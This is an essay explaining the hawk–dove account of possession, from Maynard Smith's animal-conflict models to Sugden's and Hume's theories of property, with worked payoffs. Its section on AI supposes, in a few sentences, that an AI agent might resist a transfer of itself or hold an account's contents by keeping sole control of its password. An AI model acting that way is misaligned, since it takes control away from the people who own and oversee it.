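# Property as a convention: the hawk–dove account of possession, and AI systems as owned things and as owners

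## The question and the game behind it

A student in a crowded university library leaves a jacket and a few books on a table and goes out for lunch. Another student looking for a seat will often pass this one by, although nobody is there to object and neither student has legal title to the chair. *Proxemics* (2017), a text on how people use the space around them, describes experiments of this kind that Sommer reported in 1969. The experimenters left belongings on reading-room tables and walked away. The more valuable the objects were, the longer other readers left the seat alone. When the researcher asked a neighbour to save the chair, cheaper objects were enough because a willing neighbour would defend it, although this protection weakened as the absence went on.

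Why do people and animals so often leave alone what another already possesses? Since the 1970s, biologists and economists have developed one answer, which is that respect for possession is a convention. People follow it because others do, and anyone who departs from it alone does worse. The British evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith developed the idea for animals competing over things like territory, and the British economist Robert Sugden extended it to human property. On their account, when a fight would do more harm than the prize is worth, any difference that both sides can see, such as who got there first, can settle who yields.

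The hawk–dove account of possession does not require a court or police force. Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020), in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, describe this absence of the state as arguably the account's most radical departure from competing theories of property. They also note that it is only one of many authoritative accounts of what property is. The same reasoning bears on artificial intelligence, because people and companies legally own AI systems, and some of these systems may one day be able to hold things themselves.

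### Restraint in animal fights

The game behind the account began as an attempt to explain why animals fight so gently. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, noted that males of many snake species wrestle each other without using their fangs. The Arabian oryx has horns so long and swept back that two males have to kneel with their heads between their knees to point them at each other. These cases are puzzling because the winner of such a fight gains mates or territory and therefore leaves more offspring, so one would expect natural selection to produce animals that fight to kill.

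The usual explanation at the time for restraint in animal fights was that unrestrained fighting would injure too many animals and so harm the species. Maynard Smith and Price thought this could not be enough by itself, because selection for the good of a group works only in rather special circumstances. They thought restraint must also benefit the individual animal that showed it.

They tested this with a computer simulation of five fighting strategies, running 2,000 contests for each possible pairing. A win was worth 60 points and a serious injury −100. An animal that retreated unhurt lost nothing, and short contests earned a small bonus. In a population made up almost entirely of "Hawks", which always fought dangerously, a Hawk averaged −19.5 points per contest, while a "Mouse", which ran as soon as its opponent turned dangerous, averaged +19.5. A population of Hawks would therefore not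 last, because Mice would leave more offspring and spread. The strategy that held its own against all the others was "Retaliator", which fought by conventional methods unless its opponent escalated first.

The result depended on the scores. When retreating unhurt scored as badly as a serious injury, Hawk became the best strategy, because retreating makes sense only for a contestant that still has something to gain afterwards. Maynard Smith and Price interpreted this as the case of an animal that fights only once in its lifetime, with all its reproduction depending on the outcome.

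### The hawk–dove game

*The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) uses a version with only two strategies, which later writers on property took up. Two contestants meet over a resource. Each either fights for it (Hawk) or gives way if the other fights (Dove). V is the value of the resource, and C is the cost of losing a fight. The payoffs below follow the layout in Szabó and Fáth's review of the field, *Evolutionary games on graphs*, with V = 4 and C = 6 filled in.

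| Payoff to the contestant who plays | when the other plays Hawk | when the other plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −1 | V = 4 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

Two Hawks fight, and each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 6, for an average of −1. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the whole resource, worth 4, without injury, and the Dove gets 0. Two Doves either divide the resource or each get it half the time, and each averages 2 either way. Economists call the same game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight at each other and the first to swerve loses face.

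A Dove that retreats gets a payoff of zero, which serves as a baseline. Maynard Smith and Parker were interested only in relative payoffs, meaning how much better or worse an animal does by staying to fight than by leaving to look for another territory. They measured payoffs in expected number of offspring. Fabbri and colleagues explain that Sugden adapted the model to people by replacing offspring with utility (how well an outcome serves a person's own preferences) and natural selection with learning. In his version, strategies that do well spread because people copy them or settle into them.

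Suppose the members of a large population meet in random pairs and can only choose between Hawk and Dove. If C is greater than V, neither behaviour takes over. In a population of Doves everyone averages 2, but a single Hawk would get 4 at every meeting, so Hawks spread. In a population of Hawks everyone averages −1, but a single Dove would get 0, so Doves spread.

The balance lies where the two do equally well. Let p be the share of Hawks. A Hawk meets another Hawk with probability p and a Dove with probability 1 − p, and so does a Dove, which gives these averages:

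- Hawk: p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 5p
- Dove: p × 0 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − 2p

The two averages are equal when p = 2/3. The same calculation with letters instead of numbers gives p = V/C, as Maynard Smith and Parker derived (they wrote D for the cost of injury). The population also moves back toward this balance when it is off. If half the population are Hawks, a Hawk averages 1.5 and a Dove 1, so the share of Hawks rises. If four fifths are Hawks, a Hawk averages 0 and a Dove 0.4, so their share falls.

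At the balance everyone averages 2 − 2 × (2/3), or about 0.67, a third of what they would all get as Doves. The loss comes entirely from fights. Two Hawks meet in 4/9 of all encounters, and each time one of them loses 6. That averages about 2.67 per encounter, two thirds of the resource's value of 4. Nobody can do better by switching strategy alone, because Hawk and Dove both average 0.67 against this population.

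A higher cost of fighting makes everyone better off. If C were 40 instead of 6, only a tenth of the population would be Hawks at the balance, and the average payoff would rise to 1.8. If C fell below V, the mixture would disappear and everyone would fight. With V = 4 and C = 3, for example, two Hawks average +0.5 against each other, which is better than the zero a Dove gets against a Hawk. The rest of the convention account needs C to be greater than V, because otherwise there is no reason to expect anybody to give way.

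### What it means for a strategy to be stable

Maynard Smith's term for a pattern like the two-thirds mixture is an evolutionarily stable strategy: a strategy that, once common, does better than any rare alternative that appears. The formal test has two parts. Write E(I, J) for the payoff to a contestant playing I against one playing J. Then I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J, one of these holds:

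1. E(I, I) > E(J, I), so that the newcomer does worse against the established population than its members do against each other; or
2. E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J), so that the newcomer does equally well against the established population, but the established strategy does better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against itself.

The second part covers cases like this one. Let I be "play Hawk two times in three" and let J be "play Hawk with probability q". Every J averages the same 0.67 against I, so the first part does not distinguish them. For the second part, E(I, J) − E(J, J) = 3 × (2/3 − q)², which is positive for every q except 2/3. A pure Hawk (q = 1) gets −1 against another Hawk, while the mixed strategy gets about −0.67 against a Hawk. A pure Dove gets 2 against another Dove, while the mixed strategy gets about 3.33 against a Dove. So every newcomer does worse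 than the mixed strategy once it is common enough to meet copies of itself.

Maynard Smith and Parker note that a population can arrive at this mixture in two ways. Two thirds of the animals may be Hawks for life and the rest Doves, or every animal may vary its behaviour from one contest to the next. They also note that a strategy is stable only against a specified set of alternatives. The alternatives so far ignore circumstance. A Hawk fights whether it arrived first or second, and a Dove gives way in both cases. The student in the library would presumably object if a stranger moved her jacket, but she leaves other people's jackets alone. Biologists call her strategy *bourgeois* (fight as the possessor, give way otherwise), and the simple game does not include it.

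### Asymmetry, convention and ownership

A strategy of that sort needs an asymmetry, a difference between the two contestants that both can see. Maynard Smith and Parker sort asymmetries by how they affect the contest. Some change the stakes, as when a bird that has built a nest in a territory and settled its boundaries with the neighbours would lose more by leaving than an intruder would. Others change the odds of winning, as when one animal is bigger or better armed. An uncorrelated asymmetry, at least in theory, changes neither. Their example of one is the difference between the discoverer of a resource and a latecomer, assuming that arriving first makes an animal no stronger and the resource no more valuable to it.

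They concede that a perfectly uncorrelated asymmetry probably never occurs in nature, but it is still worth studying. If a difference that affects nothing else can settle a contest, then we can explain why others defer to possessors without showing that possessors are stronger or care more. Real possessors may well be stronger and care more, but the explanation doesn't depend on it. It does require that the animals can perceive the difference. If two animals differ in size and neither can tell which is larger, the difference may decide who wins a fight, but it cannot affect who chooses to start one.

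An asymmetry can support more than one rule, such as "first come keeps it" or "first come gives it up". A convention, as the term is used here, is one of several possible stable patterns of behaviour, which each person follows because others do. The standard example is the side of the road people drive on. Sugden (1989), in *Spontaneous Order*, observes that British drivers often ignore the laws on seat belts and on sounding the horn at night, and that even people who drive drunk usually keep left. Fear of the law is unlikely to be the main reason, since the same people break other laws that carry heavy penalties. They keep left because oncoming drivers do. Sugden (2005), in *Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*, states the general condition that it is in each individual's interest to follow the rule, provided that the people he deals with follow it too. A practice that meets this condition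 is self-enforcing, because no party gains by departing from it alone.

An arrangement can be self-enforcing without being good, fair, or even efficient. The two-thirds mixture of Hawks and Doves is also self-enforcing, and it destroys most of what the contestants are fighting over.

Possession and ownership are different, though everyday speech uses the words interchangeably. Possession is physical or practical control of a thing, and ownership is a claim to it that others recognise. A thief who takes a bicycle possesses it, but its owner still owns it. Fabbri and colleagues describe possession as a relation between a person and an asset, and property as a relation between people with regard to an asset. One can gradually become the other, as at the library table. While the student is away at lunch, she has hardly any physical control of the seat, and it stays free mostly because other people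 treat her jacket as a claim. Following the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, Sugden (2005) asks in *Property* whether claims like hers could become rules of property with no legal system behind them.

Modern legal systems also require an owner to have legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties in one's own name. Adult human beings have it, and so do companies, which is why a company can own a building or owe a debt that none of its shareholders owes. A dog can possess a bone and defend it, but cannot own it because a dog lacks legal personhood.

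### Two questions about AI

Legally, an AI system today is like the contested resource in the hawk–dove game. People and companies own it (or own the computers, code and contracts that amount to it), and it owns nothing. Maynard Smith was writing about animals and Sugden about people, so applying their account to AI requires inferences that neither of them drew. It raises two questions, one about AI systems as the resource being contested and the other about AI systems as players who might own things.

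One question is whether the practice of treating AI systems as property sustains itself. In the simplest case, people and organisations compete for control of an AI system as they would for any other valuable thing. Two companies may want the same model, or a thief may want a model that a company has. The practice is self-enforcing if no contestant can do better by being the only one to break with it. It might also be self-reinforcing, meaning that its operation widens the range of circumstances in which it remains self-enforcing. Unlike a library chair, an AI agent, which is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or other software, might be able to resist a transfer or help it happen. It would then be both the resource and a contestant, a case that the two-player table above does not cover.

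The other question is whether an AI could become an owner. Here the AI agent is a contestant from the start, and the prize is something else, such as money or computing power. The difference between possession and ownership matters a good deal in this case. An agent that alone holds the password to an account controls its contents in practice, regardless of who legally owns them. Other people may or may not recognise the agent's claim. Whether a court would recognise it is a further question, which depends on legal personhood or some arrangement that stands in for it.

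Applying the game to either question requires defining V and C for each contestant. Maynard Smith measured animals' payoffs in offspring, and a lost fight meant an injury. It is much less clear what an AI agent loses when somebody takes its money or shuts it down, or what it could make the other side lose. The payoffs in the table depend on both losses.

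## Why respect for possession can sustain itself

Suppose that contestants can see who already holds the resource and can act on what they see. Maynard Smith (1982), in *Asymmetric games*, set out the conditions. Every contest is between a possessor and an intruder, both know for certain which of the two they are, and the same moves are open to both. Possession makes the resource no more valuable to its holder and gives no advantage in a fight. (His word for the possessor is "owner".)

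A strategy now has to specify what its player does in both positions. The bourgeois strategy plays Hawk as possessor and Dove as intruder.

### What each strategy earns among bourgeois players

Keep V = 4 and C = 6, and let everyone be the possessor in half of their contests. If the whole population is bourgeois, one player using each strategy would average the following:

- Bourgeois: as possessor it meets an intruder who gives way, and gets 4. As intruder it gives way and gets 0. The average is V/2 = 2.
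- Hawk: as possessor it also gets 4. As intruder it attacks a possessor who fights back, for (V − C)/2 = −1. The average is 3V/4 − C/4 = 1.5.
- Dove: as possessor it meets an intruder who doesn't fight either, so it averages V/2 = 2. As intruder it gets 0. The average is V/4 = 1.

When everyone else plays the bourgeois strategy, a player who follows it does better than one who departs from it. This satisfies the first part of the test for evolutionary stability, so the second part isn't needed.

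Against bourgeois players, a bourgeois player averages V/4 more than a Dove, so it does better whenever the resource has any value. It averages (C − V)/4 more than a Hawk, which is positive only when C is greater than V. If V is 4 and C falls to 3, a Hawk averages 2.25 against bourgeois players, who average only 2 among themselves. An intruder then gains 0.5 on average by attacking, so it has no reason to retreat.

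A bourgeois population averages 2 per contest because nobody in it fights. A population of Doves averages the same, and the Hawk–Dove mixture averages a third as much. Unlike Doves, bourgeois players can keep Hawks out, because a lone Hawk among them has to fight half the time. Bourgeois players may also average more than Doves if posturing takes effort. A worked example for students from the College of the Holy Cross subtracts points for that effort when two Doves meet. With a resource worth 50, Doves average 15 among themselves, while bourgeois players average 25 because possession decides each contest without posturing.

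Maynard Smith and Parker point out that the old mixture of two thirds Hawks and one third Doves also stops being stable once players can respond to possession. A bourgeois newcomer averages 0.67 against the mixture, the same as everyone else. Against a bourgeois player, another bourgeois player averages 2, while a player from the mixture averages only 1.33. So bourgeois players gain ground once there are enough of them to meet one another.

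Players can respect possession without expecting others to leave them in peace later in return. An intruder facing a possessor who is certain to fight gets 0 by yielding and −1 by attacking. A possessor facing an intruder who is certain to yield gets 4 by standing firm and 2 by playing Dove. Yielding is therefore the intruder's best choice in the current contest, and standing firm is the possessor's, however often each will be the possessor in future.

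The threat of a fight holds the intruder back. Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, use the term "reserve strategy" for whatever an animal does if it does fight. They note that a rule like respect for possession is stable only if the reserve strategy does enough damage, and that animals following the rule normally never show it, so C is hard to observe in a peaceful population. Respect for possession could presumably outlast the threat behind it for some time if nobody tested it.

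Respect for possession can also sustain itself when there is no risk of injury. Maynard Smith and Parker also analyse a contest in which two animals display at each other until one gives up, and both spend only time and energy. If possessors are ready to persist until they have spent more than V, an intruder can win only by spending more than the prize is worth, so it does better to leave immediately.

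### The opposite rule is just as stable

A player using the anti-bourgeois strategy gives way as possessor and fights as intruder. In a population of such players, each intruder takes the resource from its holder without a fight. The table shows the payoffs to a single player using each strategy, first in a bourgeois population and then in an anti-bourgeois one.

| One player's strategy | Among bourgeois: as possessor | as intruder | average | Among anti-bourgeois: as possessor | as intruder | average |
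|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | 4 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Anti-bourgeois | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Hawk | 4 | −1 | 1.5 | −1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Dove | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Against anti-bourgeois players, the anti-bourgeois strategy averages 2 and every other strategy averages less. A bourgeois player does worst because it fights for what it holds against intruders who always attack and, as an intruder, fails to take what possessors would have handed over. The condition for stability is again that C exceeds V. So the theory can explain why a population might use possession to settle contests, but it gives no reason to expect the possessor to keep the resource.

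In the hawk–dove model, any difference between the players, however slight, can decide who gives way if both recognise it, so the difference need not be possession. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, suggest that the contestants could equally well follow the rule that whoever is facing the sun gives way. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki compare the roles to a contract made before the game starts.

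A player's best rule depends on what the others already do. An intruder should yield if the chance that the possessor will fight is greater than V/C, here two in three, and a possessor should fight if the chance that the intruder will fight is less than that. Suppose everyone at first fights two times in three in either position. If possessors begin to fight slightly more often, intruders do better to yield, which makes fighting even safer for possessors, and the population moves toward the bourgeois rule. If intruders begin to fight more instead, it moves toward the anti-bourgeois rule. This is why, as the Helsinki notes state, a mixed strategy is never evolutionarily stable in a game with roles like these.

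If half the players are bourgeois and half anti-bourgeois, each averages 1.25, less than the 1.5 a plain Hawk would average. With these payoffs, either convention beats Hawk only when more than two thirds of the population follows it.

Biologists have found very few animals that regularly give up what they hold to newcomers. If the two rules were equally viable, we would expect many more. The biologist Alan Grafen even argued that some intruders should be more aggressive than owners, because an animal that can't breed without a territory has little to lose by fighting. So the simple game must be leaving something out.

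### Why possession and not its opposite

Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that the difference between possessor and intruder ever has no effect at all on payoffs. Suppose the resource is worth slightly more to whoever holds it, say 5 to the possessor and 3 to the intruder, with C still 6. Start with a population that ignores possession and fights two times in three. A possessor now averages 1.33 by fighting and 0.83 by yielding, so possessors should fight. An intruder averages 0 by fighting and 0.5 by yielding, so intruders should yield. The population therefore moves toward the bourgeois rule, and it would do so however small the difference in this direction. Maynard Smith and Parker proved the equivalent result for contests of display. The anti-bourgeois rule would still be stable if a population reached it, since a possessor who fought would average −0.5.

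If possessors have an advantage in fighting, the anti-bourgeois rule, which makes them retreat, can become unstable. A rule that makes one side retreat is stable only if C/V is greater than x/(1 − x), where x is the proportion of fights that side wins. With V = 4 and C = 6, the anti-bourgeois rule is no longer stable once possessors win more than 60% of their fights.

This answer gives up the assumption that possession makes no difference, but it needs only a slight advantage for the possessor to determine which rule evolves. After that, intruders are deterred mostly by the harm they could suffer in a fight, which would be nearly as great without the possessor's advantage.

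#### Meeting the same opponent again

The most popular explanation treats possession as neutral and assumes that the same two individuals meet repeatedly. If both are anti-bourgeois, the intruder takes the resource and the possessor leaves. Their positions are reversed at the next meeting, so the resource keeps changing hands indefinitely. Biologists call this "infinite regress". Kokko and colleagues describe Maynard Smith's idea as being that these animals would spend so much time moving that they would have none left for breeding. *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games* (Yee, 2003), which models human property using the hawk–dove game, also attributes the rarity of the anti-bourgeois rule to the burden of constantly relocating.

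It is less clear that the waste would make the rule unstable. Suppose that moving out and moving in each cost 0.5. Two anti-bourgeois players then average 1.5 per meeting, while two bourgeois players average 2. But a possessor who refuses to leave has to fight the intruder, which averages −1 at that meeting, while leaving costs only 0.5. A player who considers only the present meeting therefore still does better to move.

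A player who expects many more meetings might reason differently. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt (2014), in *Bourgeois versus anti-Bourgeois*, worked out when this matters. They gave each pair a fixed probability w of meeting again after every encounter, so w = 0.9 means ten meetings on average. They also included one cost for taking possession and another for giving it up. The bourgeois rule could become the only stable convention when w was above thresholds set by these two costs, while below them the anti-bourgeois rule could survive despite the waste.

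Contrary to the usual argument, Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt also found that repeated meetings can create a stable anti-bourgeois population when fighting does so little harm that only Hawk is stable in a single encounter. A plausible reason is that a possessor who gives way can expect to take the resource back next time, and so has less reason to fight for it now. They conclude that infinite regress can help the bourgeois rule to evolve but is "no panacea".

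#### Mistakes about who holds what

Maynard Smith's conditions require both contestants to know for certain who the possessor is. At the library table, a reader who doesn't notice the jacket may sit down in good faith and be surprised when its owner returns. Maynard Smith and Parker saw such errors mainly as a cause of fights, since each contestant may believe that the other should retreat.

*The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* (Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt, 2014) found that errors can also help establish respect for possession. In its model, intruders sometimes think they are the possessors, as might happen when the real possessor is away for a while. This confusion can make the bourgeois strategy stable under a wider range of conditions, even when contestants meet only once.

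A simpler calculation than that of Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues suggests why mistakes might affect the two rules differently. Suppose that some intruders wrongly think they are possessors, while real possessors never make a mistake. In an anti-bourgeois population, a mistaken intruder and the real possessor both give way, so anyone who stood firm in such a contest would take the whole resource. With V = 4 and C = 6, standing firm becomes rewarding enough to break the anti-bourgeois rule once more than one intruder in five is mistaken. In a bourgeois population, the same mistake starts a fight, which is bad for both contestants but gives them much less reason to change strategy. The bourgeois rule survives until half of all intruders are mistaken. In this simple version, errors weaken both rules, though they weaken the anti-bourgeois rule more, whereas Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues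 found that errors could also extend the range of the bourgeois rule.

In the longer model in *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, a large population of animals searches for sites. An animal scores 1 if it ends up with a site and no injury, less if it has a site but is injured, and 0 if it has no site. In earlier work on repeated contests, the bourgeois strategy had evolved only if possessors were more likely to win fights. With mistakes in the model, it could evolve without this advantage. Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues still don't think that mistakes fully explain why the anti-bourgeois rule is so rare. Their model leaves out what an animal loses by abandoning a site, such as a spider's web, and the argument from infinite regress depends on such losses. Mistakes and these losses could both help keep the rule rare in the same population.

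#### Letting behaviour change the stakes

Kokko and colleagues object to a more basic assumption, that V and C are constants. If fights are frequent, a territory is worth less, because whoever holds it will soon have to defend it again. Frequent fights also shorten lives, which leaves more territories vacant and makes waiting for one more attractive.

They therefore built a model in which the value of holding a territory depends on how the whole population behaves. Territory holders breed and "floaters", animals without a territory, don't. A floater can inspect occupied territories and challenge the holders, or it can wait until a holder dies. The loser of a fight may die too. Let a and b be the death rates of holders and floaters from causes other than fighting, s the number of territories a floater inspects per unit of time, and d the chance that a fight kills its loser. If holders fight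 with probability x and floaters with probability y, the number of floaters per territory settles at

(1 − a)/(b + s × x × y × d).

Kokko and colleagues give an example with a = b = 0.5, s = 10 and d = 0.5. If nobody fights, the formula gives one floater for every territory, and each floater finds a vacancy at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time. If everybody fights, there is only about one floater for every eleven territories, and the rate rises to 8. A floater surrounded by aggressive rivals can therefore do well by avoiding fights. If fights are much less deadly, with d = 0.1, the rate rises only to 2, and Kokko and colleagues find that a population where everybody fights will keep fighting.

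When floaters kill each other off, fewer are left to challenge a holder, so its territory becomes more valuable. More fighting therefore gives holders a reason to stand firm and floaters a reason to be careful, even though holders are no stronger than floaters.

The model often produces partial respect, in which holders always defend their territories and floaters challenge them only some of the time. Such a mixture can't be stable in the simple game with roles, where payoffs are fixed, but it can be stable in this model because each extra challenge makes the next one less worthwhile. Partial respect also avoids a problem with complete respect, under which it is unclear why an intruder would ever intrude if it always meant to retreat.

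In this model, the anti-bourgeois rule is stable whenever full or partial respect for possession is, but simulated populations rarely evolved it. Kokko and colleagues started from a population in which everyone always fights and followed its evolution under 1,000 random combinations of death rates, inspection rate and risk of dying in a fight. The population reached full or partial respect for possession in 592 cases, went on fighting in 398, and evolved the anti-bourgeois rule in only 10. In those 10 cases, holders died from causes other than fighting at an average of 44 times the rate of floaters, which would be unusual for animals that have secured a territory.

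Kokko and colleagues then let some animals be stronger than others. Strong animals accumulated as territory holders, which made floaters modestly more cautious. In one example, floaters challenged holders in about 23% of encounters instead of 40%. They take this to mean that differences in strength reinforce a convention that would exist anyway.

Of the three explanations that leave possession neutral, this seems the strongest, because it accounts for the rarity of the anti-bourgeois rule without assuming that the same pair keeps meeting or that anybody makes mistakes. It does depend on the starting point, since a population that began near the anti-bourgeois rule could have stayed there. The 592 cases also come from an even spread of possible conditions, so they can't be used to estimate how often respect for possession should evolve in nature. In the model, territories become free when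 their holders die, and rivals may kill each other in contests over them. Disputes over most human property, such as a parking space, rarely reduce the number of competitors, so something else would have to make waiting attractive.

### When one side never owns anything

In the account so far, everyone is the possessor some of the time. Maynard Smith and Parker make this assumption explicitly and mention a way it can fail. If animals settled contests by a physical feature unrelated to strength, such as skin colour, some individuals would usually have the favoured role and others would not.

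In the extreme case, there are two separate groups, and every contest is between a resident who possesses the resource and a visitor who doesn't. Residents always fight and visitors always yield. A visitor gets 0 by yielding and would get (V − C)/2 = −1 by fighting, so it does better to yield. A resident gets 4 by standing firm and would get 2 by playing Dove. The convention is therefore self-enforcing, even though it gives the visitors nothing.

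Respect for possession is just as stable when visitors have no prospect of ever becoming possessors themselves. These visitors would be better off in the violent mixture of Hawks and Doves, where everyone averages 0.67, but no visitor can bring that mixture about by fighting on their own.

The reverse assignment is just as stable. If visitors always fight and residents always give way, residents get 0 and would get −1 by resisting, while visitors take 4 each time. The payoffs favour neither group. Either arrangement could still change if many people switched at once. Under the original convention, if more than two thirds of visitors started to fight, residents would do better to yield, and the convention could reverse. Until then, each visitor who fought would lose 1 per contest on average, and might well prefer to leave the fighting to others.

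Legally, AI systems are in the visitors' position, but this does not settle whether they are contestants at all, with something to gain and something to lose by fighting.

#### A zero for everyone and a zero for one group

Yee's model seems at first to contain this case. It replaces the assumption that everyone is the possessor half the time with a parameter f, the fraction of encounters in which a person expects to be the owner. Yee calls the bourgeois strategy "Possessor" and writes h for the average cost of a fight to each participant, which makes C equal to 2h. Among Possessors, the averages are:

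- Possessor: fV
- Hawk: fV + (1 − f)(V − C)/2
- Dove: fV/2

With f = 1/2, these equal the familiar 2, 1.5 and 1. Yee wants to find out what happens when property is scarce. If there are n plots of land for N people, and nobody has more than one, each person has a chance g = n/N of owning a plot. Everyone tries once to intrude on every plot somebody else owns, so an owner defends a plot N − 1 times and intrudes n − 1 times. For a large population, this gives f = g/(1 + g).

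If there is one plot for every ten people, f is about 0.09. A Possessor then averages 0.36, a Dove 0.18 and a Hawk −0.55. The Possessor's lead over Hawk is larger than before, because people without land have more opportunities to get into fights they would do better to avoid. Its lead over Dove is smaller, because there are fewer chances to benefit from defending a plot. Yee shows that Possessor remains stable for any f strictly between 0 and 1, as long as C is greater than V, so even a tiny chance of ownership is enough. (Possessor is the only stable strategy in this version because the choice is limited to Hawk, Dove and Possessor. Yee acknowledges that the anti-bourgeois strategy is stable too when it takes Possessor's place on the list.)

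At f = 0, Possessor loses its advantage over Dove and no longer passes the test for stability. Yee calls this moot, because if nobody has any chance of owning property, there is no property. There are then no contests to settle.

The situation is different when f is 0 for only one group. If f is 0 for visitors and 1 for residents, there are as many plots and owners as before, and every contest includes a possessor who is prepared to fight. Yee's f can't represent this because it is an average that applies to everybody. With equal numbers of residents and visitors, the average would be 1/2, the same as in a population where everyone takes turns, even though half the population never owns anything.

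Yee also shows that people who respect possession and trade can do better than those who only respect possession. If an owner values a plot at 2 and an intruder values it at 6, both gain from a sale at 4. Trade would help the visitors if they had something to pay with and the residents recognised the purchase. The visitors would then own things, and their f would no longer be zero.

While visitors never possess anything, Possessor and Dove are the same strategy for them in practice, because the two differ only in what a player does as possessor. This doesn't weaken the convention, since visitors yield to residents under both strategies. But nothing in the game determines how visitors would behave if they came to hold something. They might defend it against everyone or hand it to the first resident who asked.

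## How people come to settle on possession

Sugden also uses the side-of-the-road example to argue against a long-standing aim of game theory, working out from the payoffs alone what a rational player should do. Two perfectly rational drivers with no experience of traffic would not have enough information to know which side to choose. English drivers choose easily because each has seen other people keep left and can assume that the other driver has too.

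Keeping left can be a focal point, a solution people expect each other to choose because it stands out. The idea comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling. Sugden adds that what stands out depends largely on shared experience.

People who want the same thing have a similar problem, since the payoffs of the hawk–dove game support the anti-bourgeois rule as well as the bourgeois one. Sugden argues that comparing established conventions can't explain which one a society has, since any of them would persist once everybody followed it. He looks instead at how conventions begin, and expects a society to end up with the one that catches on fastest among people who don't yet have a convention.

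### How a rule gets started

A difference becomes worth noticing as soon as a few people act on it. Suppose again that V = 4 and C = 6, and that a population ignores who came first and fights two times in three. If one person in ten switches to the bourgeois rule, first arrivals fight 70% of the time and latecomers 60%. A latecomer then averages 0.6 by yielding and 0.5 by fighting, while a first arrival averages 1 by fighting and 0.8 by yielding. Someone who notices and follows the pattern averages 0.8 overall, while someone who doesn't notice it averages 0.73. Once half the population follows the rule, these averages rise to 1.33 and 1.

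People gain more from following a rule when more people already follow it. If several rules compete, the one with an early lead attracts learners faster than the rest. A rule has a good chance of getting that lead if it relies on a difference that people notice immediately and can apply without instruction.

The first few followers still need some reason to expect others to join them. Sugden thinks they often get it by analogy. On his way to work he had to cross a bridge too narrow for two cars. The first time he met another car there, he correctly expected the driver closer to the bridge to have the right of way, because he was used to "first come, first served" elsewhere. Yee lists fisheries, groundwater, radio frequencies and satellite orbits among the fields where courts have applied versions of the same principle.

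Sugden's example of a property rule that no legislator made comes from a fishing village on the Yorkshire coast. After a storm, the first person onto a stretch of shore after high tide could take whatever driftwood he liked, and later arrivals did not interfere. He gathered it into piles above the high-tide line and put two stones on top of each. He could then carry the wood away when he chose, but he lost his right to any pile he left there for two more high tides.

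Whoever arrives first may gather the wood, and anyone on the beach can see who that is. The stones show that a person made the pile and means to come back, much as the jacket does in the library, so the gatherer can go home instead of standing guard. The time limit discourages people from claiming more than they can move, and a latecomer can check whether it has passed by counting tides. A fight with a neighbour would presumably do much more harm than the driftwood is worth, so C is well above V.

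### Need, merit and equal shares

The villagers could have given the wood to the poorest household, or to whoever had worked hardest that winter. In *Of the rules, which determine property*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume agreed that it would be better if everybody had what suited them best. But the same thing may suit several people, and people are poor judges of their own case, so such a rule would cause the quarrels it was meant to prevent.

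The game gives a rough idea of how much disagreement about need matters. Suppose everyone accepts that the needier person should have the prize, but in one dispute out of three both sides honestly believe they are needier. They fight in those cases, and the average payoff falls from 2 to 1. If this happens in more than half of all disputes, the rule stops being self-enforcing, because a person who thinks he is needier will find his opponent ready to fight more than two times in three and will do better to yield. People disagree far less often about possession, such as who was already sitting in a chair.

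Equal division is an obvious solution when two people want the same cake, because nobody has to judge need or merit. But it doesn't work for a library seat, which can't be usefully divided, and people must first agree on who gets a share. Sugden (2005), in *Possession*, discusses the oil and gas under the North Sea. Several states could claim these reserves and most of them could do the others serious harm, so they needed a division that all would accept. Equal shares would have raised the questions of which countries counted and why a country with a short coast should get as much as one with a long coast. The 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf relied mainly on nearness. Unless neighbouring states agreed otherwise or special circumstances justified another line, the boundary followed the points equally distant from their coasts. Like possession, nearness is a relation between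 claimant and thing that exists before the dispute and that both sides can check.

It is sometimes unclear who possesses a thing. Hume thought that a hunter who had chased a hare to exhaustion would consider it unjust for someone else to rush in and seize it, but that a person reaching for an apple could not complain if someone quicker took it first. The American court in *Pierson v. Post*, a nineteenth-century case that Yee discusses, took a stricter view of hunting. Post was pursuing a fox when another man killed it and carried it off. The court held that possession requires a clear act that puts other people on notice, and that pursuit was not enough. Its test is easier to apply than Hume's, but it gives nothing to the person who did most of the work.

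### Hume's rules of property

Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, compared the convention behind property to two men rowing a boat, who keep in time without having promised each other anything. He thought property arises only where people's generosity is limited, where one person can take goods from another without spoiling them, and where those goods are scarce. Nobody owns the air, for example, because there is plenty for everyone.

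In Hume's account, my neighbour leaves my goods alone on the understanding that I will leave his alone, but an intruder in the hawk–dove game yields only because the possessor will fight.

A rule that possession should be stable doesn't settle who gets what, so Hume looked for the more specific rules people use. He thought that when people first form a society, they naturally let everyone keep what they already have, because people grow attached to what they have long enjoyed and can easily do without things they never had. People also tend to add one relation to another that resembles it, so they add ownership to possession, which it resembles. In his example of this habit, a German, a Frenchman and a Spaniard quarrel over bottles of Rhenish, Burgundy and port, and an umpire who wants to look impartial gives each man the wine of his own country.

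Once a society exists, Hume thought, a rule of present possession would be disastrous, because a thief could keep what he stole. Four other rules take over:

- Occupation gives a thing to its first possessor. First possession attracts the most attention, and it leaves no interval in which the thing is open to a fight.
- Prescription gives it to someone who has held it for a long time, when nobody can any longer establish who had it first.
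- Accession gives the owner of a thing whatever is closely connected with it and less important than it.
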